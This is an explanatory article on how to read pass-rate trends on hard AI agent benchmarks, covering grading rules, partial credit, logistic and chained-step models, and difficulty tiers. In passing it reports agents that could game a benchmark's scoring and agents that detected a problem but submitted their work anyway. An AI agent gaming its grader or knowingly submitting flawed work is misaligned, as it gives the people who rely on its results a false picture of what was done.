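# How to read trends in scores on the hardest AI agent benchmarks

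## What a pass rate on a hard agent benchmark measures

An AI agent is an AI model that uses tools, such as a shell, a browser or a desktop, to work through a task over many steps. An agent benchmark is a fixed set of tasks and a rule for deciding whether each one is done. An agent's pass rate is the percentage of the tasks it completes. AI companies quote pass rates when they launch models, and forecasters fit trend lines to them.

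The hardest agent benchmarks consist of tasks that take a skilled person hours or days, and the first agents to attempt them passed very few. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika et al., 2025) collected paid freelance projects and found that the best agent of the time completed 2.5% of them to a professional standard. By late 2026, the top published scores on six benchmarks of this kind ranged from 12% to about 65%. How much progress that rise represents depends on what a single percentage point measures.

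### One task from start to finish

OSWorld 2.0, a benchmark of long desktop workflows from XLANG Lab at the University of Hong Kong, has 108 tasks, one of which is to submit an expense claim. *OSWORLD 2.0* (2026), the paper that introduced the benchmark, describes this task in some detail. The instruction, as quoted by Steel.dev, a site that tracks agent leaderboards, is one sentence: "Please help me submit a reimbursement claim in the ExpenseFlow system."

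The agent has to find everything else on a virtual machine. The machine has a desktop, a PDF tutorial for an old-fashioned reimbursement portal, messy receipts, a mailbox and a bank account that hold the order records, and an earlier report with the employee's details. The lab runs its own copies of the mailbox and the bank so that every attempt starts from the same state and a script can inspect the result. Partway through, a new email arrives and changes what the claim should contain. The records also contain an inconsistency that only the user can resolve. A simulated user with a small, fixed stock of knowledge answers if the agent asks.

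An agent benchmark tests a model plus a harness, the software that gives the model tools, manages its memory and runs its loop of actions. (Many papers say "scaffold" instead.) Claude Code and Codex, the coding products of Anthropic and OpenAI, are both harnesses. On each turn the harness passes the model a screenshot or the output of a command, the model replies with an action, and the harness carries it out. A benchmark score therefore measures the model and harness together, even when the headline mentions only the model.

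The loop ends when the agent says it is finished or reaches its limit, which is 500 steps by default on OSWorld 2.0. Tasks are long enough for the limit to matter. The median task takes a person about 1.6 hours, and Claude Opus 4.7 at its highest reasoning setting averaged 318 tool calls per task.

A grader, which can be a test script, a human judge or an AI judge, then scores the result. OSWorld 2.0 mostly uses a script that compares the final state of the machine with a list of checkpoints, an average of about 27 per task, regardless of how the agent reached that state. An AI model answers yes-or-no questions that code cannot settle, such as whether an email suits its context, and these answers supply 11.53% of the total score. An agent passes a task only if every checkpoint holds, so one that filed the right amount with the right receipts but never read the late email would fail.

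Other benchmarks have the same parts but build them differently. In one project from the Remote Labor Index, created by the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI, a client wants a 3D model of an existing engagement ring with the emerald-cut stone changed to a marquise-cut one, plus photorealistic renders in rose and yellow gold. The input is a reference photo with a specification table. According to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, the agent gets a Linux desktop with more than 30 professional applications, up to 24 hours, and a spending limit of $50 per project ($150 for Claude Fable 5, which costs more per token). Human evaluators then compare its files with those a paid professional delivered. They found Fable 5's ring much better than earlier models' attempts but still not good enough, partly because the prongs were crudely rounded, so the improvement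 did not raise the pass rate on that project.

Agents' Last Exam (Sun, Han and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of professional workflows from a group led by the University of California, Berkeley, uses projects that experts had already completed and submitted. Each project became a program that sets up a virtual machine, gives the agent its instruction and scores the output between 0 and 1 against reference files the agent cannot see. Many of these programs give no credit unless the output first meets a set requirement. For example, cutting instructions for a machine tool score 0 if the tool would collide with something, and are otherwise scored on accuracy. Each run stops after five hours, a limit that only 3.8% of runs reached in the paper's experiments.

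Sun and colleagues estimate that one attempt at a task by a leading agent costs $3 to $10 on average and takes from tens of minutes to hours. This is a large part of why hard agent benchmarks have tens or hundreds of tasks, while older question-and-answer tests had thousands, and why many published scores are based on a single attempt at each task.

### From verdicts to a score

The pass rate is the share of tasks that an agent completes to the benchmark's full standard. It is called "automation rate" on the Remote Labor Index, "binary accuracy" on OSWorld 2.0, and "resolution rate" on Terminal-Bench. The mean score is the average grade over all tasks, counting partial credit, and is usually far higher than the pass rate. When OSWorld 2.0 appeared, the best agent, Claude Opus 4.8, passed 20.6% of the tasks but had a mean score of 54.8%.

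The two measures can also rank agents differently. On the leaderboard in Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam v1.1*, GPT-5.6 Sol and MiniMax M3.1 Flash, both run in the Codex harness, have pass rates of 30.3% and 29.5%, a difference of one task out of 122. But MiniMax has the higher mean score, 58.9% to Sol's 48.4%, because it earned more partial credit across the set.

Companies choose which measure to announce, so readers can easily be misled. When OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November 2026, it claimed a lead of 5.5 points over Claude Fable 5.2 on Agents' Last Exam. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) notes that this lead is in partial credit. Snorkel AI's *Terminal-Bench 2.1* page, which includes a panel of top scores from other benchmarks, lists pass rates of 47.5% for Astra and 46.9% for Fable. Even that small gap is between results on different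 sets of tasks. Astra's result covers all 122 tasks, while Fable's covers 113 because the leaderboard dropped nine on which a fallback model had stepped in. The percentages match 58 of 122 tasks passed for Astra and 53 of 113 for Fable.

Both measures respond little to changes in ability in the ranges near their lowest and highest attainable scores, called the floor and the ceiling. *GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and Patel, 2026), which presents a benchmark of the same name from the research firm SemiAnalysis, reports that practically every model scores exactly 0 on the finance and legal tasks. One of those models may be much better at legal work than another and still get the same score. Partial credit helps somewhat. Every configuration that Sun and colleagues tested on the hardest tasks of Agents' Last Exam passed at most one task, but mean scores on those tasks ranged from 0 to 12.8%.

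A benchmark is saturated when the best systems score so close to its ceiling that it can no longer separate them. That ceiling may be below 100%, since a correct result can fail if the task is faulty.

A difficulty tier is a named group of tasks within a benchmark that its makers treat as similarly hard. Agents' Last Exam has three tiers, and its pass rate differs greatly between them. A record series plots the best score published so far by date, so it can only rise or stay level. Most charts of AI progress are record series. The points in a series may come from different models, harnesses and budgets. On the Remote Labor Index, for example, the Center for AI Safety introduced stronger harnesses together with the models that set the latest records.

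### The main benchmarks and their current scores

The table gives the best published pass rate for each benchmark. The scores come from Snorkel AI's panel as of 26 November 2026, except those for the Remote Labor Index and GDPx. Snorkel AI is a data company that helps fund several of these benchmarks. Most entries on its panel list the model but not the harness.

| Benchmark | Tasks | What counts as a pass | Grader | Best score, version and date |
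|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agents' Last Exam | 122 public tasks in v1.1 | Full credit on the task | Scripts, with hidden reference files | 47.5%, GPT-6.2 Astra, v1.1, November 2026 |
| Remote Labor Index | 240 projects | Work at least as good as the paid professional's | Human evaluators | 15.8%, Claude Fable 5 in Claude Code, mid-2026 |
| OSWorld 2.0 | 108 | Every checkpoint holds | Scripts, plus an AI judge for a minority of checks | 44.33%, Claude Opus 5 at maximum effort, 500 steps, November 2026 |
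| Terminal-Bench 3.0 | 74 | The output satisfies the task's verifier | Verifier program in a separate container | 42.7%, Claude Opus 5, November 2026 |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 66 | The output satisfies the task's verifier | Verifier program in a separate container | 64.8%, Claude Opus 5.5, November 2026 |
| GDPx | Not confirmed (11 domains) | Not confirmed | Not confirmed | 12%, best model, 2 November 2026 |

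Agents' Last Exam is often abbreviated "ALE", but ALE-Bench is a different benchmark, a set of optimization contests, and scores on the two are not comparable. Sources differ slightly on how Agents' Last Exam is graded. Snorkel AI describes the graders as deterministic, with no AI judge, while Sun and colleagues allow an AI judge for a minority of tasks with visual output, such as video clips and rendered scenes, and restrict it to narrow yes-or-no questions.

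The Remote Labor Index figure is the oldest in the table. It predates GPT-6 Astra, Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.2, so it probably understates what the newest agents would score. Some descriptions of the benchmark are even older. For example, Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index* page gives scores in the low single digits, which was accurate before mid-2026.

The OSWorld 2.0 figure is the least reliable. The leaderboard in Snorkel AI's *OSWorld 2.0* lists two scores for Claude Opus 5 at maximum effort with batched tool calls, 44.33% and 31.43%, with no explanation of the difference. Steel.dev identifies the lower score as Snorkel AI's own independent run and warns that the June and August releases of the benchmark changed tasks and grading. The higher score also doesn't match a whole number of passes out of 108 (48 passes would be 44.44%), which suggests that the run left out some tasks or that the score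 is some kind of average. It is probably better to quote both scores than to choose one.

Terminal-Bench, a set of tasks in which agents work mainly through a command line, has two rows in the table because scores on its different versions are not directly comparable. For version 4.0, the Terminal-Bench team removed eight tasks, fixed 19 and gave every task the same eight-hour limit. The rise from 42.7% to 64.8% therefore reflects both a newer model and a changed test. Snorkel AI's panel for version 4.1 lists an agent named Copilot Fusion at 71.2% and Opus 5.5 at 65.8%, one point above its result on 4.0.

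GDPx is the newest of the group and the hardest to interpret. Kan and colleagues say that safety classifiers, the filters that stop a model from helping with dangerous requests, lowered the overall scores of Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. So some of the failures on GDPx are refusals, which are weak evidence about whether the model could have done the work.

### From 2% to 6%

If the best score on one of these benchmarks rises from 2% to 6%, the change can be described as a gain of four percentage points, which sounds small, or as a tripling, which sounds large. It may also be due to chance.

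Converting the percentages into task counts is a good first step. With 50 tasks, a rise from 2% to 6% is a rise from one pass to three. On the 240 projects of the Remote Labor Index, it would be a rise from about five to about 14, which is harder to attribute to luck. The hardest tier of Agents' Last Exam had 38 tasks in the paper, so a single run can't score exactly 2% or 6%. One pass is 2.6%, two are 5.3% and three are 7.9%.

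The number of tasks does not settle the question alone, though. Which description is right depends on several parts of the measurement:

- How ability turns into passes. A long task fails if one essential part fails, so an agent can improve a great deal before its pass rate leaves the floor. Four points near zero may then reflect more improvement than four points elsewhere on the scale.
- How the makers chose the tasks and sorted them into tiers. A set with a few tasks just beyond the reach of current agents will show an early rise, and a set without them will stay flat for longer.
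- How many tasks and repeated attempts stand behind each percentage, since an agent can pass a task on Monday and fail it on Tuesday.
- How often the grader errs. At 2%, a false pass (a wrong result that the grader accepts) matters far more than it does at 60%. On a benchmark of 50 tasks, a single one could account for the whole score.
- What else changed between the two dates. A better harness, a larger budget or a new version of the benchmark can each move the score while the model stays the same.
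- How much room the benchmark has left at the top. This hardly affects a move from 2% to 6%, but it governs how far anyone can extend the line afterwards.

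## Why steady improvement looks slow near zero and fast in the middle

An agent can improve by the same amount with every release while its pass rate barely moves at first, then climbs ten or twenty points at a time, then slows again near the top. Two simple models produce this shape. In one, the agent passes a task when its ability exceeds the task's difficulty, and in the other, it passes when it gets every step in a series right. Real agents depart from both models in ways that affect how to read a trend.

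### The logistic model

The hurdle model comes from item response theory, the branch of statistics that exam boards use to place students on one scale even if they answered different questions. It gives each test-taker an ability θ and each question a difficulty b on the same scale, and relates them to the chance p of a correct answer:

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

On an agent benchmark, the test-taker is an agent (a model in its harness) and the question is a task. When the agent's ability equals the task's difficulty, the agent passes half the time. The slope *a* controls how sharply its chance of passing rises as its ability increases relative to the difficulty.

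Rearranging the formula gives ln(p/(1−p)) = a(θ − b). The left-hand side is the log-odds of passing, so the log-odds rise in a straight line with ability while the pass rate does not. Differentiating p with respect to θ shows how much a small gain in ability adds to the pass rate:

dp/dθ = a·p(1−p)

The curve's slope is largest at p = 50%, where it equals 0.25a. At p = 1% it is only 0.0099a, so the same improvement in the agent adds about 25 times as many points in the middle of the scale as it does at 1% (or at 99%, since the curve is symmetric).

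When p is near zero, 1−p is almost 1, so p grows at a rate of roughly a times p. Growth proportional to current size is exponential. The table shows scores for an agent that starts at 1% and gains one unit of log-odds per period.

| Period | Pass rate | Gain in points | Ratio to previous period |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% | | |
| 1 | 2.7% | 1.7 | 2.7 |
| 2 | 6.9% | 4.3 | 2.6 |
| 3 | 16.9% | 9.9 | 2.4 |
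| 4 | 35.5% | 18.7 | 2.1 |
| 5 | 60.0% | 24.4 | 1.7 |
| 6 | 80.3% | 20.3 | 1.3 |
| 7 | 91.7% | 11.4 | 1.1 |

The agent improved at the same rate throughout, but someone who tracks percentage points would see a slow start, faster progress in periods 4 to 6 and then a slowdown, while someone who tracks ratios would see progress fade from the beginning.

The model assumes that every agent finds the same tasks hard. *ProgramBench* (Yang, Lieret and colleagues, 2026) provides some support for this. It tested nine AI models on rebuilding 200 existing programs without seeing their source code, and found that the order of the tasks from easiest to hardest was broadly the same for each model. Small command-line utilities came out easy, and large systems such as the video tool FFmpeg came out hard.

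The model also relies on a more doubtful assumption, that one number can describe an agent's ability. *EverydayBench* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 77 everyday requests, such as comparing products or planning a trip. GPT-5.6 Sol passed nine of the 16 lookup tasks, more than any other agent, but only two of the 11 analysis tasks. Claude Opus 5.5 passed eight lookup tasks and six analysis tasks. The task counts are small, but the results suggest that an overall pass rate combines several abilities, and that a new agent may improve on only some of them.

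### How the spread of difficulty changes the curve

A benchmark's pass rate is the average of its tasks' individual curves, and this average depends on how spread out the difficulties are. Suppose every task in one benchmark has difficulty 5, while another benchmark has tasks spread evenly from 0 to 10. Both have an average difficulty of 5, and a = 1 for every task.

| Ability θ | All tasks at difficulty 5 | Tasks spread from 0 to 10 |
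|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.7% | 6.9% |
| 1 | 1.8% | 13.1% |
| 2 | 4.7% | 21.3% |
| 3 | 11.9% | 30.5% |
| 4 | 26.9% | 40.2% |
| 5 | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| 6 | 73.1% | 59.8% |
| 7 | 88.1% | 69.5% |

On the narrow benchmark, the first three units of ability add 11 points and the next three add 61. On the wide one, each unit adds between six and ten points, so the trend is nearly straight. The slow start followed by a rapid rise therefore occurs mostly on benchmarks whose tasks are about equally hard. A benchmark that mixes easy and hard tasks shows progress earlier and has no similar rapid rise. Mixing can only flatten the curve, because an average can't be steeper than the steepest of its parts.

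The slope a matters too, and repeated runs give some idea of its size. If an agent passes every run of a task or fails every run, its chance of passing that task must be near 100% or 0%. If most tasks are like this, few lie on the gradual part of the curve. METR, a research organisation that measures how long a task agents can complete, has run many models several times on the same tasks. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) reports that Drew Nguyen and William Fithian analysed that data and found that 83% of the sets of repeated runs were all passes or all failures, compared with about 60% expected if the runs had been independent.

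This suggests that the curves for single tasks are fairly steep, and that a benchmark's pass rate rises gradually mainly because its tasks differ in difficulty. In the extreme case, where an agent always passes tasks below its ability and always fails the rest, the pass rate is the share of tasks with b below θ. The benchmark makers' choice of tasks would then determine the shape of the trend.

The average curve can also be a poor guide to a typical task. Zhao describes work by Jonas Moss, who fitted an item-response model to METR's data and let tasks of the same length differ in difficulty. This changed the estimated task length at which agents succeed 80% of the time by about a factor of ten.

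### Chained steps

The other route to the same shape needs no difficulty scale. Suppose that a task has n steps, that the agent gets each one right with probability s independently of the others, and that one wrong step ruins the result. The chance of getting the first two steps right is s × s, and the chance of getting all n right is:

p = s^n

An agent that gets each step right 95% of the time passes 0.6% of 100-step tasks. At 98% per step it passes 13%, at 99% it passes 37%, and at 99.5% it passes 61%. The pass rate rises from almost nothing to over half while an already competent agent becomes only slightly more reliable at each step.

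When errors are rare, s^n is close to exp(−n(1−s)), where n(1−s) is the average number of errors per attempt. An agent that averages five fatal errors per attempt almost never passes, and one that averages one passes about 37% of the time. Halving the error rate raises the pass rate to its square root, so a 1% pass rate grows tenfold to 10%, while an 81% pass rate grows by only a ninth, to 90%.

The chain model with 100 steps implies that errors per step fell from about 3.8% to 2.8% when the score rose from 2% to 6%. The same proportional cut in errors would take an agent from 37% to 49%. If the model holds, the 4-point gain near zero and the 12-point gain further up represent equal improvement.

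Toby Ord, a researcher at the University of Oxford, applied this idea to METR's data in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025). METR had tested agents on 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, cybersecurity and machine learning, and recorded how long each took a person. Ord proposed that an agent has a constant chance of failing during each minute of work, measured in the time a person would take. This chance is called the hazard rate in survival analysis, the branch of statistics that studies when things fail. A constant hazard rate makes success decline exponentially with task length, like the decay of a radioactive isotope, so each agent has a half-life, the task length at which it succeeds half the time.

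In the half-life model, the chance of completing a task does not depend on how it is divided, so an agent is as likely to complete a 60-minute task as six 10-minute tasks in a row. Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of completing it. As Ord puts it, an agent with a 50% chance of completing Monday's work has only a 25% chance of completing both Monday's and Tuesday's. The model also implies that an agent is 99% reliable only on tasks up to about one seventieth of its half-life, which is under a minute for an agent with a half-life of one hour.

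Suppose a benchmark consists of eight-hour tasks and an agent's half-life doubles at regular intervals. Under the chain model, an agent with a half-life of 30 minutes passes about one task in 65,000, which would appear as zero on any real benchmark. At a half-life of one hour it passes 0.4%, and the next four doublings take it to 6%, 25%, 50% and 71%. The chain model therefore implies less warning than the logistic curve does, because scores stay too low to measure for a long time and then pass quickly through 1% and 2%.

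Ord presented this as suggestive. He judged that the exponential curve, with one parameter, fitted METR's data about as well as METR's own curve, with two, and he called for a formal statistical comparison. He also noted that people were an exception in the same data. They succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half. A constant hazard would put them at about 6% on 12-hour tasks, but they succeeded on more than 20%. One possible reason is that people are better at catching and correcting their mistakes.

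### Where the chain breaks

The chain model assumes that an error is final. But agents sometimes notice a failed command and try something else, and they have become better at this. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), the METR study that Ord used, Kwa, West and colleagues compared failed runs by an early GPT-4 model with failed runs by a newer one. They found that the newer model adapted to its mistakes much more often instead of repeating the failed action. An agent that recovers from most of its errors can pass long tasks despite a mediocre error rate per step, so progress may come from better recovery even if the number of initial mistakes stays the same.

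On desktop work, however, recovery was still rare in mid-2026. *OSWORLD 2.0* classified what agents did at each stage of their runs and found that every model spent less than 7% of its effort on recovery and repair. Some detected a problem and submitted the work anyway. The chain may therefore describe agents on that benchmark better than agents in a code editor, where a failing test shows where the mistake is.

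It is also doubtful that errors at different steps are independent. Khanal, Tao and Zhou (2026), in *Beyond pass@1*, argue that errors cluster, because "a confused agent tends to stay confused". Clustering can greatly change the pass rate. Suppose an agent gets every step right in half its runs, and in the other half has lost track of the task and gets each step right 90% of the time. Its average success per step is 95%, which would give a pass rate of 0.6% over 100 steps if errors were independent, but the actual pass rate is 50%.

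Steps also vary in difficulty and in how many there are per hour of human work. Khanal and colleagues ran ten open-source models on 396 tasks that take people anywhere from under five minutes to over two hours. On software engineering, the average partial-credit score fell from 0.90 on the shortest tasks to 0.44 on the longest. On document processing, it fell only from 0.74 to 0.71, so a single hazard rate per minute of human work cannot describe both.

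Ord has since dropped the assumption of a constant hazard. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, published in February 2026, he concluded that an agent's risk of failure falls as it gets further into a task. He was responding to Fergus Hamilton, who had fitted a Weibull curve, a standard survival curve with one extra parameter called the shape. A shape of 1 means a constant hazard, and a lower value means a declining one. Zhao reports that Hamilton's estimates were between 0.6 and 0.9 for leading models and about 0.37 for people.

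This fits an earlier finding by Kwa and colleagues that the task length at which agents succeed 80% of the time is four to six times shorter than the length at which they succeed half the time. A constant hazard predicts a factor of about three, and a Weibull shape of 0.75 predicts 4.5. With that shape, the agent in the eight-hour example would pass 3.7%, 14%, 31%, 50% and 66% of tasks after successive doublings, instead of the 0.4%, 6%, 25%, 50% and 71% expected under a constant hazard. Its score would start rising from near zero earlier, but less steeply.

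An apparent decline in hazard doesn't show that agents become less likely to fail as they go along. Tasks of the same length can differ in risk, and Ord noted in 2025 that averaging over such tasks would make a constant hazard look like a declining one. Zhao proves a stronger result. Whenever the curve of success against task length suggests a declining hazard, a constant or even rising hazard within each task could have produced the same curve. In one simulation, every task had a constant hazard but the tasks differed in risk, and the fitted Weibull shape was 0.53, which would normally indicate a declining hazard.

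Repeated runs can help tell these cases apart. Suppose an agent passes half its runs on tasks of a certain length. If every task is a coin flip, two runs of the same task will both pass a quarter of the time. If the agent passes half the tasks every time and fails the rest every time, two runs will both pass half the time. Zhao used this kind of agreement between runs to re-examine METR's data and found no clear sign of a declining hazard in any model. For the five most capable models in METR's older data release, the evidence suggested a rising hazard.

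This last result should carry limited weight. It comes from a single-author preprint and depends on several assumptions that cannot be tested with the data. In the newer release, it disappears when only tasks with measured human times are counted. The result could also mean that human time is a poor guide to difficulty, even if the risk stays constant within each task.

Real pass-rate curves are flatter than the pure chain predicts. Working out s from a reported pass rate by assuming 100 independent steps, then predicting the next few scores from small gains in s, will therefore usually exaggerate how suddenly the score will rise.

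### Strict pass rules

A benchmark's makers also decide how much of a task an agent must get right to pass. A stricter rule works like a higher difficulty b for every task, so the same agents score closer to zero.

EverydayBench shows how large this effect can be. An AI judge scores each part of the agent's output from 1 to 5, and a task passes if the weighted average is at least 85% of the maximum and no part scores below 3. Huang and colleagues recalculated the results of 1,463 runs with other cutoffs. The share of runs that pass is 53.9% with a cutoff of 75%, 31.7% with 85%, and 7.4% with 95%. On a task with four equally weighted parts, an agent can lose at most one point in total and still meet the 95% cutoff.

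The cutoff also changes how far apart two agents appear to be:

| Cutoff | Claude Opus 5.5 | GPT-5.5, high effort | Gap in points | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 85.7% | 39.0% | 46.8 | 2.2 |
| 85% | 54.5% | 22.1% | 32.5 | 2.5 |
| 95% | 11.7% | 1.3% | 10.4 | 9 |

Every row describes the same work. If the two models had been an older and a newer release from one company, the strict cutoff would have shown a ninefold improvement, or a gain of only ten points, while the lenient cutoff would have shown a gain of 47 points. GPT-5.5 passes no tasks at the 95% cutoff at either low or medium effort, but at the 75% cutoff it passes 22% at low effort and 39% at medium. The ranking of agents is much more stable than the pass rates, and becomes noticeably less stable only at 95%.

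ProgramBench is stricter still, because a rebuilt program must pass all its hidden tests, and the median task has 770. In May 2026, none of the nine models fully solved any task. Yang and colleagues also counted programs that passed at least 95% of their tests, and Claude Opus 4.7 had the most, with six out of 200 (3.0%). If the tests were independent, a program with a 99.5% chance of passing each one would have only a 2% chance of passing all 770. At 99.9%, the chance would be 46%. Real tests are not independent, since one missing feature can cause dozens to fail together, but scores on a benchmark like this may well stay at zero for some time and then rise quickly.

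All-or-nothing grading does not always keep scores near zero, though. ITBench-AA, a benchmark from IBM and the testing firm Artificial Analysis, tests how well agents diagnose failures in computer systems. An agent gets no credit for an incident if it misses any root cause. The best model still scored 46.7%, according to *Agentic Tests Beyond the Bug Hunt*, an article from DeepLearning.AI. Naming every cause of one incident probably involves meeting far fewer conditions than reproducing a whole program.

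OSWorld 2.0 publishes both a strict and a lenient measure for every model, so it shows how one turns into the other. These are the results from its launch in June 2026 for models that made one tool call per step:

| Model | Mean score (partial credit) | Pass rate (every checkpoint) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.7-Plus | 21.5% | 2.8% |
| Kimi 2.6 | 22.1% | 4.6% |
| MiniMax M3 | 22.3% | 4.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 41.5% | 8.3% |
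| Claude Opus 4.7 | 49.1% | 13.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 49.3% | 18.5% |

From MiniMax M3 to Sonnet 4.6, the mean score rises by 19 points but the pass rate rises by less than four. From Sonnet 4.6 to Opus 4.8, the mean score rises by only eight points but the pass rate rises by ten. The pass rate rises slowly near zero and faster in the middle, here across models instead of over time.

The table also shows that the checkpoints are far from independent. If an agent passed each of a task's 27 or so checkpoints independently with a probability of 49%, it would complete the task about once in 200 million attempts. Opus 4.8 completed nearly one in five, so it must have done some tasks very well and others badly. On this benchmark, differences in difficulty between tasks seem to matter much more than independent slips within a task.

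### The dispute over sudden jumps

Researchers argued about this effect before agent benchmarks became common. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), Jason Wei and colleagues collected tasks on which small language models did no better than chance and larger ones suddenly did well. They called these abilities emergent and said that extrapolating from smaller models could not have predicted them. That claim worried people who wanted advance warning of dangerous abilities.

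Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that the suddenness mostly came from the choice of metric. In arithmetic, one of their main examples, exact-match scoring counts an answer only if every digit is right, so the score behaves like s^n, where s is the chance of getting each digit right and n is the length of the answer. When they rescored GPT-3 models' answers by the number of edits needed to correct them, the jump became a smooth improvement. They also produced apparent jumps in image models by deliberately choosing harsh metrics.

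One answer was that strict metrics often measure what people care about. A sum with one wrong digit is wrong, and an expense claim with the wrong amount is useless even if its attachments are correct. On this view, the jump in useful output is real even if the underlying ability grew smoothly. Schaeffer and his coauthors had not ruled out real jumps, since their claim was only about how to explain those already reported.

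In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024), Zhengxiao Du and colleagues tracked models during training and compared their scores with their loss, a measure of how well they predict text. On some tasks, scores stayed at chance until the loss fell below a certain level, then rose, even with continuous metrics. Switching to a continuous metric therefore removes some jumps but not others.

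Evidence is mixed on whether partial credit on agent benchmarks is a reliable early sign of task completion. At the launch of OSWorld 2.0, four configurations had almost the same mean score, between 48.9% and 49.5%, but their pass rates ranged from 13.0% to 18.5%. The difference is about six tasks, so some of it may be luck. But *OSWORLD 2.0* also reports that extra computation mostly raised partial credit, and that the strong agents differed more in how often they finished tasks than in partial credit. Yang and colleagues similarly warn that although the share of tests passed on ProgramBench is useful for comparing models, it does not reliably match how much of the program works, and one failed test can reveal a fundamental flaw.

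Partial credit is probably best treated as a second measurement with its own weaknesses. A rising mean partial-credit score can't show how soon a pass rate near zero will start to rise.

### Why a low score does not predict a take-off

Neither model gives a reason to expect a steep rise soon just because a benchmark is at 2% and S-shaped curves start slowly. The logistic formula relates the pass rate to ability, not to time. The series from 1% to 80% assumed that ability grows by one unit per period. If ability stops growing at period 2, the score stays at 6.9%.

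Agents can stop improving in one respect while companies keep spending on another. On OSWorld 2.0, GPT-5.5 completed about 14% of tasks whether it had 150, 300 or 500 steps, so a shortage of steps was not what held it back.

Some tasks may also be impossible for the agents being tested, however capable they become in other ways. One OSWorld 2.0 task includes an advertisement that keeps moving across a booking page. The agent takes a screenshot, thinks, and clicks where the close button was, but the button has moved by then. Better reasoning does little to help, because the agent is still acting on an outdated screenshot. Tasks can also be impossible because they contain mistakes.

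A few impossible tasks lower the maximum score slightly. Even if most tasks are impossible, the early trend can look almost the same as on a benchmark with none. Suppose agents can only ever pass 10% of the tasks. An agent that starts at an overall pass rate of 1% and gains one unit of log-odds per period on the possible tasks would score 2.3%, 4.5%, 6.9% and 8.6% over the next four periods. If every task were possible, the same rate of improvement would give 2.7%, 6.9%, 17% and 36%. The difference is 0.4 points after one period, which is less than one task on a benchmark of 200, and 27 points after four.

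A score of exactly zero is even less useful for predicting when scores will start to rise, because the agent could be just short of its first pass or very far from it. If partial scores on tasks no agent has passed keep rising from one model to the next, ability is probably still improving, although the tasks may still contain a last step that no agent can complete.

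## How difficulty tiers are drawn and how they shape the trend

Benchmark makers may call a task "hard" because it takes people a long time, because experts consider it difficult, because it has features likely to cause trouble, or because current agents fail it. The same task is often hard by one definition but not by another, and a rising pass rate means something different under each. If tasks are labeled "hard" because agents failed them, the pass rate can rise even though no agent has improved.

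### Four meanings of "hard"

METR grades its tasks by how long they take a skilled person. This makes a trend easy to interpret, because if agents pass more eight-hour tasks than they did last year, they can do longer work. The label also stays the same as models improve, although the tasks in the group may change. *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) reports that METR increased the number of tasks of eight hours or more from 14 to 31. It also changed or removed other tasks because their descriptions were confusing, agents could game the scoring, or the scoring had errors. The estimates for the 14 models METR re-tested changed somewhat as a result.

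Human time is an imperfect measure of difficulty for agents because people and agents find different things hard. *ComponentBench* (Guan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested seven AI models on single elements of web pages, such as date pickers and sliders. Measured by human time, adjusting a slider or dragging an item up a list would be among the easiest tasks in any benchmark, because people do either in one or two steps. But the models' average pass rate on these elements was below 60%.

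Mathematics benchmarks usually rely on expert judgement to set tiers. FrontierMath, for example, sorts problems by how advanced they are. Agents' Last Exam uses expert judgement to decide which tasks to admit. It asked professionals for projects that had taken them days or weeks, and reviewers rejected anything too small. Applying a color filter to a video was too small, but moving a running cheetah from one video into another was acceptable because it combines tracking, masking, compositing and color matching. A rising pass rate on such tasks shows progress on work that professionals consider substantial. But tasks that pass the same kind of review can differ greatly in how hard they are for agents. In June 2026, the best agents passed more than a third of one group of tasks and almost none of another.

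Makers can also define difficulty by features of the task. ComponentBench gives each task a difficulty label, from L0 to L3, before any agent attempts it. One task shows three similar tables, for orders, invoices and payouts, and asks the agent to filter only the invoices and click that table's own "Apply" button. The label is L2, or "hard", mainly because the tables are easy to confuse. If agents start to pass more tasks like this, the makers have some idea which obstacle they have overcome, though the makers may be wrong about what makes a task hard for agents.

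The most direct way to define a hard task is as one that agents fail. *AutoDataBench* (Luo, Wang et al., 2026) used a version of this definition to judge tasks written for training AI models. It counted a task as suitably difficult if one model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, passed it between one and four times in six attempts. Five AI agents wrote new tasks for this model after reading records of its earlier attempts, and only 15% to 25% of their tasks fell in that range. Human experts might do better, but the result suggests that it is hard to predict how difficult a task will be for a model without running the model on it.

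Six attempts are also too few to measure difficulty precisely. A task the model passes 5% of the time has a 26% chance of at least one success in six attempts, which is enough to enter the range. A task the model passes half the time has a 12.5% chance of falling outside it.

### The three tiers of Agents' Last Exam

Agents' Last Exam mixes these definitions. Sun and colleagues introduced its tiers to save money, so that developers could run part of the public set instead of all of it. They describe the tiers as follows:

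- Near-Term (67 tasks) contains work that current agents can partly complete. Sun and colleagues recommend it for routine comparisons.
- Full-Spectrum (55 tasks) covers each of the benchmark's 55 fields of work with at least one task. The makers chose it for coverage, so it isn't really a difficulty tier.
- Last-Exam (38 tasks) contains the hardest work, on which most agents pass nothing. Sun and colleagues suggest keeping it for milestones.

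The paper and its appendices give no rule for assigning a task to Near-Term or Last-Exam. The tier descriptions refer to how agents performed, which suggests the makers sorted the tasks at least partly by results. The tiers also overlap, since their sizes add up to 160 but there are only 152 distinct tasks.

These are the results of four configurations in June 2026. Each cell gives the pass rate, then the mean score with partial credit. ALE-Claw is a simple harness that Sun and colleagues wrote.

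| Model and harness | Near-Term | Full-Spectrum | Last-Exam | All tasks, pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 in Codex | 38.1% / 64.7% | 22.7% / 36.0% | 0.0% / 11.2% | 24.0% |
| GPT-5.5 in ALE-Claw | 32.8% / 67.4% | 23.6% / 41.1% | 2.6% / 12.8% | 23.0% |
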